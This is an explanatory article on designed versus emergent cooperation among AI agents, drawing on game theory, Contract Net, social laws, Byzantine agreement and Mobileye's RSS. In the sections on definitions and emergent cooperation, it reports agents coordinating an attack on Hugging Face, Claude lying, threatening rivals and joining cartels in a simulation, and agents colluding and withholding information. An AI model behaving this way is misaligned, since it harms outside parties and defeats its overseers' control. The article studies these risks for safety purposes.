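# Designed and emergent cooperation among AI agents

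## What makes cooperation designed or emergent

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction from people. Agents increasingly act alongside other agents, as when self-driving cars share a road, pricing programs set prices in the same market, or copies of one language model split a coding job. Agents cooperate when they adjust their actions to one another to advance a shared goal or each other's separate goals. Sometimes an engineer arranged this cooperation, and sometimes nobody planned it. The difference matters for safety because an engineer can usually say under what conditions planned cooperation will hold, which is much harder to say of cooperation that agents learned on their own.

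David Manheim's LessWrong post *Collaboration-by-Design versus Emergent Collaboration* argues that most research on multi-agent systems assumes agents whose makers meant them to cooperate. Work on distributed consensus, where separate machines have to settle on one answer, takes for granted that every machine was built to reach agreement. The research also includes protocols for contracting tasks out to other agents, which go back at least to Contract Net in 1980. Contract Net leaves the usual market failures in place and probably adds some, because the individual contract is the unit of interaction. Typical AI systems maximise some score of their own, and getting those to collaborate is a very different problem. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly observes that most earlier machine learning work trained the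 agents together on a single goal, which leads to cooperation as a matter of course. Success in such experiments is weak evidence of how agents from different makers will behave when they meet for the first time.

One remedy is to give agents good enough models of each other to work out how to collaborate, but Manheim doubts this would work. When a group is stuck in a poor arrangement, the first agent to leave ends up worse off, so it has to foresee that the others will follow. An agent that is part of the world it is modelling can only do this imperfectly. Building collaboration in from the start is "much easier", but Manheim thinks the race between AI developers makes this unlikely to happen. Developers could also restrict what agents may do, as Mobileye does with its safety rules for self-driving cars, but this looks intractable wherever nobody can define safety well.

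The post asserts the point about races without arguing for it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) partly supply an argument in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They distinguish economies of AI agents that are built deliberately from those that emerge as adoption spreads, and they expect the second kind unless something changes. No single actor controls how far such an economy stays sealed off from the human one, because that depends on many actors' choices. Sealing it off deliberately is therefore a collective action problem, and people would have to cooperate before they could design agents that cooperate. A race between developers plausibly poses the same kind of problem, because a firm that spends months making its agents work well with a rival's agents bears the delay alone but shares the benefit.

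A commenter under the post doubted that design was needed. The commenter argued that nobody would call a system generally intelligent unless it appeared to have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and aims to those it communicates with. Collaboration should then arise much as it does among humans, "with many of the same warts", provided that the system is roughly our equal rather than far above us. The reply in the thread was that humans do not collaborate by default either. Social pressure during evolution produced the habit, and it works mainly through social structures. Besides, systems well short of general intelligence can pose existential risks.

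*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) provides some evidence on this disagreement. It tested eight language models in a turn-based environment where agents lost nothing by helping each other and were all told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To separate models that could not cooperate from models that could but did not, the experimenters then automated one side of the communication. They found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. The result does not refute the commenter, because OpenAI has since replaced both models and general capability is not the same as theory of mind, but it makes it hard to believe that models become cooperative just by becoming more capable.

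### The two definitions

Cooperation among AI agents is designed when it results from choices a designer made to produce it, either in the agents or in the rules they act under. It is emergent when no designer specified it and it arises from incentives, learning or the dispositions of trained models.

The words "in order to produce it" are needed because people design every AI agent, so almost any habit of an agent results from somebody's choice. In July 2026, for example, a large group of OpenAI's agents, running in what were meant to be separate tests, coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes one important cause was subagent training, in which a model learns to work under an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. OpenAI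 wanted its agents to defer to an orchestrator, but not to a crowd of their peers. Under the definitions above, deference to an orchestrator is designed cooperation and deference to peers is emergent, even though the same training probably contributed to both.

### Two games

Whether cooperation needs designing depends a good deal on what the agents stand to gain, and two simple games from game theory cover most cases. In the better known one, the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) notes that the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

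| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, an agent gets 5 for defecting (the temptation) and 3 for cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating (the sucker's payoff). Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it is better whatever the partner does. The partner faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when both could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. An agent that switches from mutual defection drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. A game like this, in which each agent gains by defecting though all do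 better if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma.

The argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Even an agent with a perfect theory of mind would defect, because defecting is the best reply whatever the partner does. Some dispute this when the partner is a near copy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes their reasoning. If the other agent runs on the same model, it will probably choose as I do, so my cooperating is evidence that it will cooperate too, and I should therefore cooperate. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is sound, since my choice does not cause my partner's. The disagreement has some practical interest for AI because agents often meet others built on the same model.

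The other game is the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Rousseau. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) gives a version in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hare is worth 3 and a hunter can catch one alone. A stag is worth 4 to each, but only if both hunt it.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither strategy dominates. If the partner joins with probability *p*, hunting stag pays 4*p* on average, while hunting hare always pays 3. Stag is therefore the better choice only when *p* is above 3/4. A hunter who thinks the odds are even expects 2 from hunting stag and does better hunting hare. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, which makes this a coordination game, one with several stable outcomes in which agents gain by settling on the same one. Cooperation is harder in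 larger groups. If a hunt needs all ten hunters and each joins independently, each must be about 97% likely to join before hunting stag is worth the risk, since the chance that the other nine all join is then 0.97⁹, just over 3/4.

So the commenter's expectation looks much more plausible in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, an agent that can tell whether its partner will join, or can convince its partner that it will, has solved most of the problem. Skyrms shows that repeating a prisoner's dilemma can turn it into a stag hunt.

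### What a designer can change

A designer who wants cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can work on three things, each of which changes a different part of the table above.

The most obvious things to design are the agents' goals and training. Suppose the designer trains both agents to value the sum of the two payoffs. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to each agent, one-sided defection 5, and mutual defection 2. Each agent now does better by cooperating whatever its partner does, so the dilemma disappears. This is roughly what happens when a single company trains a team of agents on a common score. However, it requires access to every agent, and Hammond and colleagues warn that such interventions are unlikely to help when independent, self-interested developers have built the agents.

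Cooperation can also come from the rules of interaction. Suppose the agents keep their selfish goals, but an outside authority fines every defector 3. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2 instead of 5, and mutual defection yields each player −2. Any fine above 2 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. A cooperation mechanism is a change to the rules, such as this fine, that makes cooperation stable among self-interested agents without altering their goals. The fine works as long as someone can detect defection and collect it.

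Finally, the designer may control which actions are permitted. If the system does not let agents defect, the only possible outcome is 3 each, whatever the agents' goals or incentives. A social law is a restriction on actions that a designer fixes in advance for all agents, to keep them from interfering with one another. The hard part is specifying in advance which actions count as defection, which is feasible on a road but may not be in an open-ended office task. Manheim raises this worry about domains where nobody can define safety.

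### Where unplanned cooperation comes from

Emergent cooperation also has more than one source. One is repeated play, where an agent that expects to meet its partner again may cooperate because the partner can retaliate against defection. Nobody has to specify this cooperation, but it lasts only while future payoffs matter enough to the agents.

Learning is a separate source of cooperation, because agents that adjust by trial or by imitation may come to cooperate without calculating anything, though they may equally learn not to. In a large population that plays the stag hunt in random pairs, each member might occasionally copy whoever is doing best. If fewer than three quarters hunt stag, the hare hunters earn more, and imitation moves everyone towards hare. Above three quarters, it moves everyone towards stag. A population of hare hunters therefore stays as it is. Skyrms reports an exception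 that he found with Robin Pemantle. If agents also learn whom to hunt with, and change partners faster than they change strategies, the stag hunters find one another and prosper, and imitation slowly converts the rest. But if the learning rule changes slightly, so that agents choose the best response to their last partner instead of copying the most successful member, the group splits into stag hunters and hare hunters who never interact. It is therefore risky to predict emergent cooperation from the payoffs alone.

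A third source of cooperation is the dispositions that trained language models already have when they first meet. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found that such agents often do each other favours although they have separate objectives and no explicit incentive to help. Training can also make agents less helpful to each other. Anderson describes how Anthropic's Claude lied, threatened rivals and cooperated in illegal cartels in a business simulation named Vending Bench Arena. Anthropic traced this behaviour to business-specific training and to training meant to make the model resistant to hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model, Opus 4.8.

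Most real systems mix design and emergence, and a mixture sometimes does best. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), a study of more than 25,000 task runs, compared several ways of organising teams of language-model agents. Teams whose agents acted in a fixed order but chose their own roles did 44% better than fully autonomous teams and, in a test with sixteen agents, 14% better than centrally controlled ones. Because these teams combined a designed order with an emergent division of labour, it makes more sense to apply the two labels to parts of a system than to whole systems.

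### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways interaction among agents can go wrong. In miscoordination, agents with the same objective fail to act together on it. Conflict, in their broad sense, is any outcome between agents with partly different objectives where some agent could have done better without making any other worse off. Mutual defection, with a payoff of 1 each, therefore counts as conflict. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, typically secret and harmful to someone else.

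The stag hunt falls between the first two. Two hare hunters have failed to coordinate, but their objectives are not identical, since each cares about its own catch. A purer case of miscoordination comes from a driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but weak reasoning did not cause these failures. Each model followed a workable convention that it had learned from people who wanted it to cooperate with other drivers. Designed cooperation can fail in this way whenever the designers have not coordinated with each other.

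Cooperation becomes collusion when it harms people outside the game. If the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are shops and "cooperate" means keeping prices high, the outcome of 3 each is good for the shops but bad for their customers, whose losses are not in the table. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, but greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse. Remedies for one problem can also worsen another. Anderson argues that training agents to be fully cooperative makes collusion more likely, that competitive training encourages conflict, and that rewarding each agent for its own contribution to a group encourages free-riding and false claims of credit.

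To judge a case of cooperation, one therefore has to know what produced it and what condition sustains it. In the stag hunt the condition is a partner who joins more than three times in four, and under the system of fines it is an authority that notices defection. It also matters whether anyone can check the condition before the agents are deployed, which is fairly easy for a rule that someone wrote down and much harder for a disposition acquired in training. Finally, one has to ask whom the cooperation harms, because the agents' own payoffs may not reflect that harm, as with the two shops.

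## Protocols and rules for agents built to comply

The conditions that sustain cooperation are easiest to check when one designer controls every agent, or can at least bind them all to the same rule. The agents must still divide the work, avoid interfering with each other, and agree on the facts when some of them malfunction. Computer scientists have a well-studied design for each of these problems.

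### Dividing the work

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) proposes a way for agents with tasks to hand out to find suitable idle agents, without a central controller that knows what every agent is doing. The agent that hands out a task is the manager, and the agent that carries it out is the contractor. These roles apply only to a single contract, so an agent can be a manager in one and a contractor in another. A contractor that splits its task and hands out the parts also becomes a manager. Orchestrators in today's teams of language models delegate work in much the same way.

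Smith's example is a simulated network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Node 25, a processor, needs sensor data, so it acts as a manager and broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet (it must have a sensor and be in area A), the information a bid must include, and a deadline. Each eligible sensor node ranks the announcements it has received and, once idle, bids on the highest-ranked one. Sensor nodes rank nearby managers higher, so they wait until just before the deadline to bid in case a nearer manager announces a task. Node 42 bids by giving its position and listing its three sensors.

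The manager ranks the bids by its own standard, here a good spread of locations and sensor types. It sends node 42 an award that names two sensors to use. Bids are binding, so node 42 cannot refuse. The contractor then reports its results, either in instalments or all at once. If a contractor breaks down, the manager can detect this and announce the task again.

Smith lets the user decide what a bid should contain. Suppose three robots bid the number of minutes each task would take them, and their true times are as follows.

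| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1** | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| **Robot 2** | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| **Robot 3** | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The manager announces A, B and C in that order and always takes the lowest bid. A robot that wins a task stops bidding. If all three robots are honest, robot 1 gets A, robot 2 gets B and robot 3 gets C, for a total of 9 minutes of work, which is the least possible. If robot 2 instead bids 1 for A, it wins A, which actually takes it 4 minutes. Robot 1, though honest, then gets B with a bid of 5 instead of A. Robot 3 still gets C, and the total rises to 13 minutes. The manager may notice that A took four times as long as robot 2 bid, but by then it has already awarded B.

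Honest bids do not guarantee a good result either. If robot 2 really needed 12 minutes for task B, the same procedure would give A to robot 1, B to robot 3 and C to robot 2, for a total of 15 minutes. Giving A to robot 2 and B to robot 1 would reduce the total to 13, but the manager assigns A before it looks at the bids for B. Manheim had this kind of failure in mind when he objected, in *Collaboration-by-Design versus Emergent Collaboration*, to treating the individual contract as the basic unit.

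### Keeping out of each other's way

Robots with separate tasks can still collide, block corridors or take each other's tools. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) cites a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed individually by members of the department. One programmer could in principle plan for every encounter, but would have to reprogram all the robots whenever one joined or left. The robots could instead negotiate each time they met, but with a hundred robots this might take most of their time. If every robot keeps to the right, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating and without one programmer planning every encounter.

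Keeping right is an example of a social law. Formally, a social law is a set of constraints, each of which forbids one action in every state where a given condition holds. Each action has at most one constraint.

Forbidding all movement would prevent every collision, so Shoham and Tennenholtz also define when a law is useful. The designer lists the states that agents may need to reach, called focal states, such as being at a loading bay in a warehouse. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that will bring it to any other focal state, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer ways to reach its goal.

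They illustrate this with robots on a grid of *n* by *n* cells, where two robots collide if they are in the same cell. Their first traffic law makes every robot move constantly along a single loop that snakes through the whole grid. All the robots move at the same pace, so none catches up with another, and each can reach any cell within about *n*² steps. But on a grid of 100 by 100, a robot headed for the cell just behind it has to take 9,999 steps.

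The second law is much more efficient, but it requires robots that can see into neighbouring cells. It lays one-way lanes over the grid, with alternate rows running right and left and alternate columns running down and up. Robots cross junctions in order of arrival and follow a prescribed circuit inside the blocks between lanes. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that no collisions occur and that a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes roughly *t* + 2*n* steps, so a trip of *n* steps takes about three times as long. Each robot still chooses its own destinations and route. The proof requires a fairly empty grid, in which the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of *n*.

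Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote these laws by hand. They also proved that finding a useful law, given a description of the agents and the focal states, is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a problem of designing a law. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*". In the law-design problem, an agent has to pass through one state for each clause. It can get past a clause with the action "*x*" only if the law forbids the action "not *x*", and likewise for the other variables. A law that lets the agent through every clause gives a solution to the puzzle, so a fast way to find laws would also solve the puzzle quickly.

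The designer has to find a law only once, before the agents start work, which makes this less discouraging than it sounds. The problem also becomes tractable if an agent's state splits into a few components, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component.

### Agreeing when some agents are faulty

Contract Net and the traffic laws assume that every agent follows the rules. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked how a group can agree when some members may do anything, including telling different members different things. They describe a commanding general who sends an order to his lieutenants. Loyal generals represent working computers, and traitors represent faulty ones. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

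Three generals cannot manage this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant has to attack, because a loyal commander told him to. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and tells the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second lieutenant honestly reports that his order was to retreat. The first lieutenant has received the same messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant has to obey his own order and retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

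The result extends to larger groups. Suppose six generals could cope with two traitors. Then three generals could cope with one traitor by each simulating two of the six, because the traitor would control only two of the simulated generals. This is impossible, so six generals cannot cope with two traitors. The same argument shows that tolerating *f* faulty agents requires at least 3*f* + 1 agents.

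Four generals can reach agreement even if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends his order, each lieutenant passes on what he heard to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three values he holds. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two correct values out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three values and reach the same decision. With more traitors, the generals repeat the relaying, and the number of messages grows quickly. For *n* generals and *f* traitors, it is on the order of (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)…(*n* − *f* − 1), or 6 for four generals with one traitor and 3,024 for ten generals with three.

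The bound of 3*f* + 1 holds for what Lamport and colleagues call oral messages, whose content the sender controls completely. If generals can sign messages in a way that nobody can forge, the lieutenants can detect a treacherous commander who sends two different orders by comparing what they received. Agreement is then possible with any number of traitors. In both versions, messages between loyal generals must arrive intact, and a general must be able to tell when an expected message has not come.

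### A rule for self-driving cars

The best-known recent attempt to bind agents from many makers to one set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving technology company Mobileye. RSS expresses mathematically the legal duty to take reasonable care. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes it as an alternative to road tests, which the paper argues cannot prove a self-driving car safe. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, its maker would have to test it for roughly 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software.

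The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. The gap has to be long enough for the rear car to stop in time if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. Let *v* be the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The rear car responds after *r* seconds, accelerates by at most *a* in the meantime, and then brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *B*. The minimum safe distance is

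*d* = *vr* + ½*ar*² + (*v* + *ar*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car takes 1 second to respond, may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² at least. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car covers 21.5 m before it responds, reaches 23 m/s, and needs another 529/8, or about 66.1 m, to stop. The front car stops in 400/16, or 25 m. The safe distance is therefore about 63 m. If the rear car responded in half a second, about 43 m would be enough.

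When the gap becomes too short, the rear car has *r* seconds to respond and must then brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. This provably prevents rear-end collisions, because the gap must become unsafe before the cars can collide, and at that moment it is still just long enough for the required response.

In traffic, a car works out the limit that each nearby car places on it and obeys the strictest. This works because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose rules that do not contradict each other. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

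Other rules cover reckless cutting in, right of way, places with limited visibility, and the duty to avoid an accident when possible without causing another. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, and that there would be no accidents if every road user followed the rules. It does not guarantee that a car will never be in an accident, since a car with others on every side cannot stop one of them from hitting it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions in the direction of travel. The proof does not cover sideways movement.

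RSS has influenced an industry standard but is not one itself. The engineering association IEEE used it as the starting point for a standard on automated driving decisions, according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*. The published standard, IEEE 2846-2022, favours no particular technology, and Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* describes RSS as one of several pieces of research behind it. The standard specifies the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to consider in a set of traffic scenarios. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* gives guidance on finding values for those assumptions, though IEEE's working group cautions that complying with it does not guarantee that a system is safe overall. IEEE approved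 an amendment to the standard in 2025.

### Testing the assumptions

In all these cases, the designer gets a guarantee whose assumptions can be listed, though they can still be false. If a car under RSS hits the one ahead, an investigator can check whether the rear car responded late or braked too gently, whether the front car braked too hard or reversed, and whether the sensors misjudged the gap.

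The first assumption is that agents comply, though the designs differ in how many must do so. Contract Net and the traffic laws need all agents to comply, while Byzantine agreement with unsigned messages needs more than two thirds. Manheim is therefore only partly right that work on consensus assumes agents built to reach it. An RSS car avoids hitting the car in front if it follows the rules and the front car stays within the assumed limits, but preventing all accidents would require everyone to comply.

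Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge that they assume obedience and leave open what happens if some agents disobey. Tennenholtz (1998) adds that when each agent has a different designer, obeying some laws may be irrational. A law to keep right solves a coordination game and needs little enforcement, because a robot that drives on the left while all others keep right endangers itself. But if other robots will brake to avoid a crash, one that refuses to give way at a junction saves time by delaying them, and its designer may be tempted to let it.

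Language models make compliance harder to verify, even when one company controls all the agents. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) notes that older agents acted on beliefs, goals and plans that a programmer wrote explicitly, whereas a language model's knowledge is a black box. Developers cannot simply add a rule and have the model reliably adopt it. A rule in the prompt applies only to the current session, and retraining is costly. A designer can still enforce a social law from outside by giving the agent no tool for the forbidden action. If the law exists only as an instruction, the designer needs to test whether the agent follows it.

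False bids also become more likely, because a model may misjudge its own abilities without intending to deceive. The traitor bound has a related weakness, since the designer must know in advance how many agents might be faulty. Seven agents can tolerate two independent faults, but if all seven are copies of one model, a flaw in that model may affect all of them.

The second assumption is that the designer knows the domain. The traffic laws suppose that robots move in step and, in the more efficient version, that they can see the next cell. In RSS, the rear car cannot know exactly how hard the front car can brake. If the front car in the example above brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m instead of 25, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 6 m/s. A designer who assumes harder braking makes the model safer but slows traffic. At the extreme, each driver would treat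 the car ahead as if it were stationary, and the gap would grow to almost 88 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. Where the agents are unknown or keep changing, the designer may not be able to work out a law in advance. Shoham and Tennenholtz ask whether agents could then settle on one by trial and error, which is how conventions form without a designer.

Harm is the hardest of the three to specify. On the grid, it is two robots in one cell. On the road, a collision is almost as clear, but RSS must also distinguish assertive from aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that this distinction depends on what a society accepts. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. Their method ensures that all working computers use the same input,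 even if a faulty sensor has made that input meaningless. Contract Net contains no definition of harm, so it would divide the work of a cyberattack among compliant agents just as it would divide the work of mapping traffic.

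## The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Agents may cooperate even when no common designer has bound them to a rule, if they expect to deal with each other again, because an agent that gains by defecting now can lose more later. The political scientist Robert Axelrod did the most to popularize this idea. Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, concluded that cooperation based on reciprocity can be stable among egoists without a central authority, provided that "the shadow of the future is long enough". The payoffs used earlier make it easy to calculate how long that is.

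### How much the future has to matter

The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff n rounds away has weight δⁿ. Discounting can reflect impatience or doubt about whether there will be another round. An agent that cares equally about all rounds, but expects each to be the last with probability 0.1, has a δ of 0.9.

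Suppose both players use permanent retaliation, which means cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting for ever. A player that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player that defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. If δ is simply the chance of another round, the game must last at least two rounds on average.

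Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It punishes less, because a defector can restore cooperation after one bad round. A player that defects once and then cooperates gets 5 and 0 in the first two rounds instead of 3 and 3, and the later rounds are the same either way. A single defection therefore gains nothing if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3.

These thresholds depend on the payoffs. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes an older study of seven versions of the game, in which cooperation rates ranged from 26.8% to 77.4%. The least cooperative version gave a player 50 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, −1 for mutual defection and −50 for cooperating with a defector. Under those payoffs, both permanent retaliation and tit-for-tat need a δ of at least 49/51, or about 0.96.

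Cooperation also takes some trust, even when δ is above the threshold, because the choice between permanent retaliation and permanent defection is a stag hunt, as Skyrms observed. With the usual payoffs and a δ of 0.9, permanent retaliation is the better choice if the chance that the partner also plays it is above about 6%. With a δ of 0.6, that chance must be above 50%.

### The folk theorem

The threat of retaliation can stabilise many arrangements besides full cooperation. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem because it was known among them in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin gave the theorem its best-known modern form in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986).

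Their statement starts from the worst that the other players can do to player *i*. If *gᵢ* is that player's payoff in a single round, *aᵢ* its own action and *a₋ᵢ* the actions of everyone else, this minimax payoff is

*vᵢ\** = min over *a₋ᵢ* of max over *aᵢ* of *gᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*)

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's minmax payoff *vᵢ\** is 1, because a player whose partner always defects can still get 1 by defecting. A list of average payoffs (*v₁*, …, *vₙ*) is feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes produces it. It is individually rational if *vᵢ* > *vᵢ\** for every player. According to the folk theorem, for any feasible and individually rational payoffs there is some δ₀ < 1 such that, whenever the discount factor δ is between δ₀ and 1, the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium in which each player *i* averages *vᵢ*.

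In the simplest proof, everyone follows an agreed plan and holds any player that departs from it to its minimax payoff forever. But punishing may hurt the punishers, who then have no reason to go through with it. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore looked for equilibria in which carrying out the punishment is also in each player's interest. In their two-player solution, both players respond to a deviation by minimaxing each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the plan. Any further deviation restarts the count. With three or more players, they need an extra condition to ensure that the group can reward those who punish. Without it, the theorem can fail. For instance, if all players always receive the same payoff, nobody can punish another without suffering just as much.

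Tit-for-tat does badly by this standard. If a partner who also plays tit-for-tat defects once, a player who retaliates gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, while a player who lets it pass gets 3 in every round, which is better for any δ above 2/3. Permanent retaliation does not have this problem, because once both players expect defection, defecting is each one's best reply.

Rasmusen (1992) summarises the theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes, which makes it a poor tool for prediction. Mutual cooperation is one equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma if δ is high enough, but permanent defection is an equilibrium at any δ. Outcomes can also be very unequal. If one player always cooperates while the other defects in every second round, the first averages 1.5 and the second 4. If either can answer a departure from this pattern with permanent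 defection, the arrangement is stable for any δ above about 0.84, because the exploited player would average only 1 by refusing. The theorem also applies to shops that collude to keep prices high. It can show that a pattern of behaviour could last, but not that agents will arrive at it. Experiments are needed to settle whether trained agents find the cooperative equilibria.

### Axelrod's tournaments

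The theorem also gives little guidance to a player that does not know its partner's strategy. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) held a computer tournament to find practical advice, with programs submitted mainly by experts in game theory. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and the highest total score won. A match would earn each program 600 points if both always cooperated and 200 if both always defected.

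Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points per match, just ahead of the runner-up's 500. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport submitted it (a different Rapoport, Amnon, wrote the 2015 critique). The top eight entries were all "nice", meaning that they did not defect first, at least until the last few rounds. The eighth averaged 472 points, and the ninth, which was not nice, averaged 401.

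Axelrod then published an analysis of the results and held a second tournament with 63 programs. Entrants could study the analysis but did not know how long the matches would last. He drew the lengths in advance, and they averaged 151 rounds. Tit-for-tat won again. He credited its success to four properties. Being nice kept it out of needless conflict, retaliating at once discouraged further defection, forgiving helped restore cooperation, and behaving clearly let other players understand it.

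This does not show that tit-for-tat is the best way to play, though many readers thought it did. Rapoport and colleagues point out that two lower-placed programs largely decided the ranking among the eight nice ones, which mostly cooperated with each other. They re-scored the first tournament in two stages, with three groups of five and a final between the group winners. Over all 756,756 ways of dividing the programs, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time and the original runner-up 30%. They also note that tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match, so it comes last if one counts victories instead of points. This objection is weaker, because a player that only wants to beat its partner has no reason to cooperate and is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

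Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs to run again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's more elaborate variant, which had originally come third, won 31%. So chance played some part in tit-for-tat's original win, though it was the most likely winner. Knight and colleagues also found that the other entries helped tit-for-tat, since many entrants had read about the first tournament and written programs that worked well with it. When they added 209 newer strategies, Borufsen's program was the best of the original entries, in 16th place. Most of the strategies above it were ones researchers had optimised by computer.

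Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, explain that those winners had an advantage because their makers had trained them against the same library of opponents. But tit-for-tat did not stand out in random selections from that library either, typically finishing about a third of the way down the table across more than 5,000 ordinary tournaments. Reciprocity is a good policy among reciprocators, but how well it works elsewhere depends on the other players.

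### A known last round

If both players know which round is the last, both defect in it, because no later move can punish them. In the round before, both know that the other will defect next whatever happens, so both defect then too. The same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin note that defection in every round is then the only equilibrium, however long the game. Axelrod (2000) argues that players who do not know when the game will end, by contrast, have both an incentive and an opportunity to cooperate through reciprocity.

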